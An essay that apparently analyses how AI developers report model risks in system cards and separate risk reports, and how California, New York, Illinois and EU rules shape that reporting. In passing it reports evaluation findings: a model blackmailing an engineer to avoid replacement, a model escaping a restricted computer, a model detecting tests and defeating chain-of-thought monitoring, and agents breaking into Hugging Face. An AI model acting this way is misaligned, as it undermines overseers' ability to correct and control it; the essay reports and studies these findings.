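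In the same exchange, Drake Thomas of Anthropic said that his first drafts had been blunter about how inadequate the company's methods would be for a superintelligent system, and that with more time he would have pushed for different wording. Revision made the card less alarming on this point, the opposite of what one would expect if Anthropic were using danger to sell the model. Thomas did not say who softened the language, but his lack of time is a small, direct example of how a launch can affect risk reporting.

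### Blackmail, a sandwich and a psychiatrist

Publicity can also distort risk reporting by rewarding the findings that make the best stories. In the card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead, and news organisations reported the blackmail widely.

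A reader who went to the card for details of the blackmail was surprised to find only "several lines" and complained in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post about evaluation reports. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic had presumably not expected so much attention, and that the card had 30 pages on alignment. A company planning a publicity campaign around the blackmail would probably have written more about it.

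He also pointed out that, according to Anthropic, its case for releasing the model depended mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, and not on the alignment tests. The capability tests made for much duller stories, so the public heard most about a finding that had little to do with the release decision.

The attention may have had some benefit. The following month Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a much fuller study that tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios and found that rival models also resorted to blackmail. But anyone who had read only the May headlines could have thought the problem was unique to Claude.

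Something similar happened with Mythos. During one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a restricted computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and according to a footnote, the researcher found out from an unexpected email "while eating a sandwich in a park". According to the neighbouring footnote, which is less memorable but more important, the model had not shown that it could reach its own weights, the files it would need to run independently of Anthropic.

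Another story, Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), came from the card's chapter on model welfare and led with the 20 hours of psychiatry Anthropic had arranged for Claude. The psychiatrist's assessment takes up about three pages of the card. The chapter on cybersecurity, which was Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the model, is only seven pages long, although Anthropic gave more detail in a separate technical post.

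A much drier passage matters more for Anthropic's safety framework, which sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of research progress into one. None of the headlines quoted here mentions whether Mythos crossed it. Anthropic's own measurements suggested that its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the change in the trend. It concluded that human researchers had caused the acceleration, so Mythos had not crossed the threshold. The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved, which Anthropic acknowledged it could substantiate least in public. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but ordinary readers have to trust the company.

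### Whether calling candour hype discourages it

Developers might respond to accusations of hype by disclosing less. Unravelling, the process that pushes sellers to reveal bad news, weakens if readers dismiss admissions of danger as sales tricks and do not penalise rivals that say nothing. A safety team that wants to publish an embarrassing incident would then find it harder to persuade the rest of the company.

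There is little sign that this has happened at Anthropic. After the blackmail coverage, it published a longer study, and the alignment chapter grew from 30 pages in the Opus 4 card to 91 in the Mythos card. The cut to that chapter in September 2026 has several other possible explanations. Anthropic may also have gained more from the publicity than it lost from the criticism. A developer that gets less attention for its warnings might react differently, and Anthropic's page counts cannot show what other developers decided to leave out.

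Anthropic has faced pressure to sound more cheerful. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason the public viewed AI negatively. He blamed long-standing distrust of companies and governments, and doubted that the glitzy, positive marketing campaign some people had recommended would help.

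Critics are less likely to discourage candour if they question the evidence for a warning. A developer can answer Khlaaf's complaint about missing metrics, for example by publishing how many false alarms its model raises for each real flaw it finds. Curl's maintainers provided that kind of figure for one piece of software, and it did more to put the claims about Mythos in proportion than speculation about Anthropic's motives. If critics object only that a warning is good for business, a developer has no obvious way to satisfy them except by withholding the next warning.

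## What happens when risk reporting has its own document or legal duty

Companies can report a model's risks in a separate document from the one that promotes it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all done some version of this, and lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have begun to make parts of risk reporting compulsory. But the company selling the model still writes almost all of the reports, so separating the documents doesn't remove the sales motive.

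### How three developers divide the material

Google separates capability claims from risk reporting most clearly. It launched Gemini 4 Argon in two stages, starting on 30 September 2026, when it announced a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". The first users were trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind programme, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, companies and subscribers, and Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

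The 14-page model card covers the training data, benchmark results and intended uses, and briefly summarizes the safety tests. Nearly all the detail on risk is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a public, 217-page document. It has chapters on misuse (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) and on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop the model. The report also has a section on Google's elicitation methods and a list of the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment, which a sales document would have little reason to include.

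The short card does mention the main dangers. According to thezvi, its summary acknowledges that Google cannot rule out various thresholds. The long report specifies that, without safeguards, Argon might be approaching the levels at which it could give significant help with major cyberattacks, provide dangerous biological information, or undermine human oversight.

Anthropic still puts benchmarks and safety results in one long system card at launch, but it now makes its overall argument about risk in a separate report. Since February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, has committed it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The report covers several models together and explains how their capabilities, the main threats and the safeguards combine into an overall level of risk. The public version has some passages redacted, and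 in some circumstances outside reviewers see a fuller version.

Anthropic had tried out this kind of document the year before with its *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, which builds its case from numbered claims, including that the model is weak at deception on complex tasks and has no consistent dangerous goals. For both claims, Anthropic asks whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. It also admits that it lacks high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage capabilities. A critic can challenge each claim separately, which is much harder to do with a list of scores.

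A regular schedule also moves some of the work out of the last weeks before a launch, when risk reporting is most likely to be crowded out. But models can change faster than the reports. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 just under ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a model can be released and replaced between two risk reports. The developer then has to explain in the system card what the new model changes, under the same launch pressure.

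OpenAI has done roughly the reverse of Google. It puts most of its benchmark results in the announcement and publishes its system cards, which are mainly about safety, on a separate website. There, the company can revise a card after launch and list the revisions in a change log. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026. On 3 August, it added tests in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red looked for ways to make the models ignore higher-priority instructions. The log makes such additions easy to find, but these results weren't in the card when people were choosing the model in July.

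| | Google (Gemini 4 Argon) | Anthropic (since February 2026) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main place for benchmarks | Announcement and short model card | Announcement and system card | Announcement |
| Main account of risk | Separate safety and security report | System card, with the overall argument in a risk report | System card on a separate site |
| When it appears | By the wider release, 13 days after the first announcement | Card at launch, risk report every three to six months | At launch, with later additions |
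| Who can read it | Anyone, with some details withheld | Anyone, with redactions | Anyone |

### Whether separation removed promotion from the Argon report

thezvi approved of the division between a short card and a long report, but still found "some issues with spin" in the long one. Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, and he thinks it chose between them so that Argon always won. He considers the results on sycophancy the clearest case.

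Google's executive summary does compare Argon with different older models on different measures. As he summarises it, Argon improves on Gemini 3.1 Pro at refusing to produce forbidden content and outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash at resisting prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to take control of a model. This is consistent with his charge but does not prove it. Gemini 3.1 Pro belongs to the more powerful line of models, while Gemini 3.8 Flash is more recent, so there are reasons to use either. Google may also not have run every test on both. Readers would need both older models' scores on every measure to tell whether Google had picked the weaker one for each comparison.

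A developer can make a new model look better by seeing the results before choosing which older model to compare it with. Suppose the new model and two older ones are equally good, and their scores differ only by chance. The new model beats an older model chosen in advance half the time. If the developer chooses after seeing the results, the new model appears to win two-thirds of the time, because it loses only when it comes last of the three. On 30 such measures, that would mean about 20 apparent improvements instead of 15.

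The GPT-5.6 card shows how much the choice of comparison model matters. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 after an adjustment for length, which is better than its predecessor GPT-5.5 (56.5) but worse than the much older GPT-5 (57.7). The harder version of the test shows the same pattern, with 33.1 for Sol, 31.5 for GPT-5.5 and 34.7 for GPT-5. OpenAI printed all these scores in one table, so readers can see both the gain and the loss. When it had no GPT-5.5 score for one of its prompt-injection tests, it put a dash in the table. Developers can prevent the problem thezvi describes simply by using a fixed set of comparison models, whatever kind of document they publish.

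He also complained that Google often focused on the wrong details and gave scores without enough information to interpret them. A developer can fail in this way without trying to promote its model. Google kept its account of safeguards vague to protect trade secrets, which is understandable but leaves readers less able to judge the safeguards the release depends on.

The Argon report also contains findings that would not help to sell the model. Argon detects much more often than earlier Gemini models that it is being tested, and it can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Google also added three assessments, covering the automation of its own AI research, the risk of losing control of its models, and the models' alignment. The report therefore gives outsiders much more to examine than the card could, even if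 thezvi is right about the comparisons. But Google could still present its safety results favourably after moving the benchmarks elsewhere, and it had a reason to, because those results also help to sell a model.

### What California requires at launch

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million.

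A covered developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Part of the report is basic information such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its safety framework
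- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

Summaries are therefore enough under SB 53, and developers do not have to report the number of attempts in a test, human baselines or the results that would have changed the decision. The Act also allows them to include the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. This makes part of the system card compulsory without requiring developers to separate it from the launch material. A card as short as Google's could in principle comply if its summary covered every item on the list.

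The compulsory part is also narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving threats such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Bias, invented facts and carbon emissions fall outside this part of the law. These are largely the topics on which Reuel and colleagues found thin and in some cases declining reporting.

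The rule on timing depends on the meaning of "deploy". Under the Act, making a model available to a third party for use counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving Argon to its first users may or may not have counted, because Google wanted their feedback but also expected them to find flaws in real software. If it did, the report was due on 30 September. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an online index, lists the Argon card as "updated" on 13 October. It does not give the date of first publication, so it doesn't show whether Google had a card ready two weeks earlier.

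#### False statements and redactions

Unlike the voluntary system, SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

This rule applies to a developer's statements wherever they appear, so liability does not depend on having a separate document. A developer could break the law with a misleading sentence about biological weapons in a launch announcement as easily as with one in a risk report. A separate document may still help, because a company's lawyers will probably check a formal risk assessment more carefully than a sentence in an advertisement. That care could improve accuracy, but it could also lead staff to replace a clear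 admission with a vaguer one.

Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This makes silence less ambiguous than in Dye's model, because readers can see from a marked redaction that the developer withheld something. But the law requires only summaries, and a developer can leave a finding out of a summary without marking a redaction.

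Only the state Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For any company in the large category, one maximum penalty is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer would probably worry more about the publicity, or about seeking government contracts after breaking a law.

### The European report that the public does not see

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still show compliance by other means.

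Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a model report by the time they put a model on the European market. They can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if they have supplied an interim version and the Office accepts that they are acting in good faith. The Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions.

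The Code asks for much more in a report than California does. A developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and explain how it decided to go ahead. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The three biological-risk reports that Reed and colleagues examined all left out something similar, namely which results would have changed the conclusion. The Code also asks for random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations, so that officials can judge the results without relying on examples the developer picked.

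The public gets much less, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of the model report, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary has to include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards, but the signatory can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its protections if published. It doesn't need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

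A typical system card could supply the public summary and much of the evidence for the full report. It could replace the full report only if it also contained the detailed justification and the conditions that would make that justification fail.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Due | Before or at deployment | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible short extension |
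| Detail on severe risks | Summaries of assessments and results | Full justification, evidence and safety margins |
| Public version | The report itself, with explained redactions | A summary, if necessary for assessing or reducing risk |
| Can a system card satisfy it? | Yes, if it contains the required items | It can serve as the public summary, but usually not as the full report |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

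A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million under the EU's AI Act, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Act also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request, so a developer that hides an unwelcome result from officials risks a penalty.

### New York, Illinois and the first disputes

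New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach to published frameworks and transparency reports, but developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. It also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A developer that prepares a card for California can probably reuse much of it in New York.

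Illinois adds audits from 2028. These could matter more than another duty to publish, because an auditor with enough access can compare a developer's statements with its internal records. Their usefulness will depend on whether auditors see all the test results or only documents the developer prepared for them.

*Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* discusses a change Anthropic made to a security requirement shortly before a launch. Greenblatt could not tell from the public documents how many employees the new rule covered, what had prompted it, or why the company believed it still complied with its own policy. He argued that trusting such policies would require, at a bare minimum, more outside visibility, auditing and public risk assessment, although he appreciated that Anthropic keeps a public record of its changes.

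In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

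The Midas Project relied on two of OpenAI's own publications, the framework and the model's system card. Under a voluntary system, a mismatch between them would only have been embarrassing. SB 53 made it a possible offence, which gives developers a reason to make their cards accurate, but also to write frameworks so loosely that no card could contradict them.

By the end of 2026 there had been little time for formal enforcement. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August, and the New York and Illinois duties had not yet taken effect. California's Attorney General can investigate without announcing it, so a lack of public penalties would be weak evidence that developers were following the law.

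### The case for a separate document

A separate risk report has a stated purpose, so readers can judge whether it succeeds. If a system card contains 50 pages of benchmarks and a thin account of biological risk, the developer can reply that the card is an overview of the model, but it can't say that about a document titled "Safety & Security Report".

A separate risk report also lets the developer write for a particular reader. A regulator may need thousands of words on how testers tried to bypass a safeguard, which would be useless to someone choosing a coding assistant. Google's report can go into that detail because everyone else can read the 14-page card. A developer with a single document has to either lose the non-experts or leave out detail that specialists want.

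Separating risk reporting may also help with staff time. Giving a safety team its own document, schedule and approval process fits Holmström and Milgrom's advice about hard-to-measure work fairly well, but having the same people write a separate file in the same final week does not. This is a reason to prefer Anthropic's regular reports on this point, even though Google's report on Argon is more closely tied to a particular model.

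### The case against it

Most people will read only the short document. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*, published as the model became widely available, led with the model's benchmark results, including 68.90% on the Vals Index of professional work, compared with 66.97% for Claude Opus 5.5. One article is little evidence about the coverage as a whole, and Google also put its main warnings in the short card. But a purchasing manager who is emailed the 14-page card may never learn that the other 217 pages exist.

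A developer can also split its risk reporting across documents, leaving the reader to piece it together. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's limitations, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) likewise refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. Referring back avoids repetition when the models are alike, but it works less well if the reader has to work out which older findings still apply to the new model.

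Confidential reports can benefit people who never see them if the AI Office uses the evidence to make a developer improve its safeguards. However, researchers cannot find errors in reports they cannot read, and customers cannot consider them when choosing a model. A developer might even publish less than before, on the grounds that the proper authority already has the details. The Office could limit this loss of public information by stating publicly what it had checked, as McCaslin and colleagues suggested for details too dangerous to publish.

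Legal minimums could also become the norm. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice but does not require it, so a two-page summary and a 217-page report could both comply. A company's lawyers may ask why it should publish the longer report, since each additional page might contain a statement someone could challenge.

A legal minimum still improves reporting by developers that would have published less. If SB 53 had been in force and had covered Grok 4, for example, xAI's 42-day delay in publishing a card would have been illegal. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was not "frontier". SB 53 replaces that kind of judgment by the developer with a threshold based on computing operations. The threshold is crude, since a model trained with less computing can still be dangerous, but a developer cannot change it to suit a launch.

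### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence

Google's history seems to offer a test of whether separate documents improve risk reporting. Its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2025, had only six pages, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, and Google promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was fully available. By November, Google was publishing a separate risk report, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, with the model's launch card. The risk report covered the same main areas of misuse as the Argon report, which followed less than a year later, and took an "exploratory approach" to misalignment.

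But the improvement was not steady. In February 2026, thezvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run its frontier safety tests on the model but given only a quick summary of the results. SB 53 was already in force, so the law did not by itself produce a long public report. Google did have a plausible reason for brevity, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached no new alert thresholds.

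Several things changed between February and October. Argon was much more capable, and Google could no longer rule out that it had reached some of the company's thresholds. European officials gained the power to issue fines. Rival developers had published long cards, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which drew more attention to how companies control their models. thezvi quotes Google as saying it expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and the risks called for more transparency and public accountability. That is probably part of the reason, but a company that wanted to avoid a fine or keep up with Anthropic might have said the same.

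Comparing a developer's risk reporting before and after a law takes effect can overstate the law's effect. Suppose the developer's reporting grows from 50 pages to 100 in the year after the law takes effect, while a similar developer outside the law goes from 50 to 90 because its models had also become more dangerous. The best estimate of the law's effect is then 10 pages rather than 50. Even that estimate assumes that the two developers' reporting would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and that the second developer was not copying the first.

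Good comparison groups are hard to find. California's law covers all the leading American developers, and most of them also signed the European Code. Meta refused to sign the Code, but it must still comply with the AI Act, and the models it releases differ from Google's in ways that affect what it must report. Companies below the $500 million limit have fewer duties, but they also have smaller safety teams and usually less capable models.

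Comparing models from the same developer at about the same time would be more useful. Google published its short card for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and the long Argon report in October, under the same California law and with largely the same staff. The contrast suggests that how much Google writes about a model depends heavily on the model's importance and danger. Researchers could learn more by tracking specific items, such as human baselines or the number of attempts in a test, across many models before and after each legal deadline. If those items became more common only in reports on the risks a law covers, while reporting on bias and emissions stayed the same, the law would be a more convincing explanation than a general trend towards longer documents.
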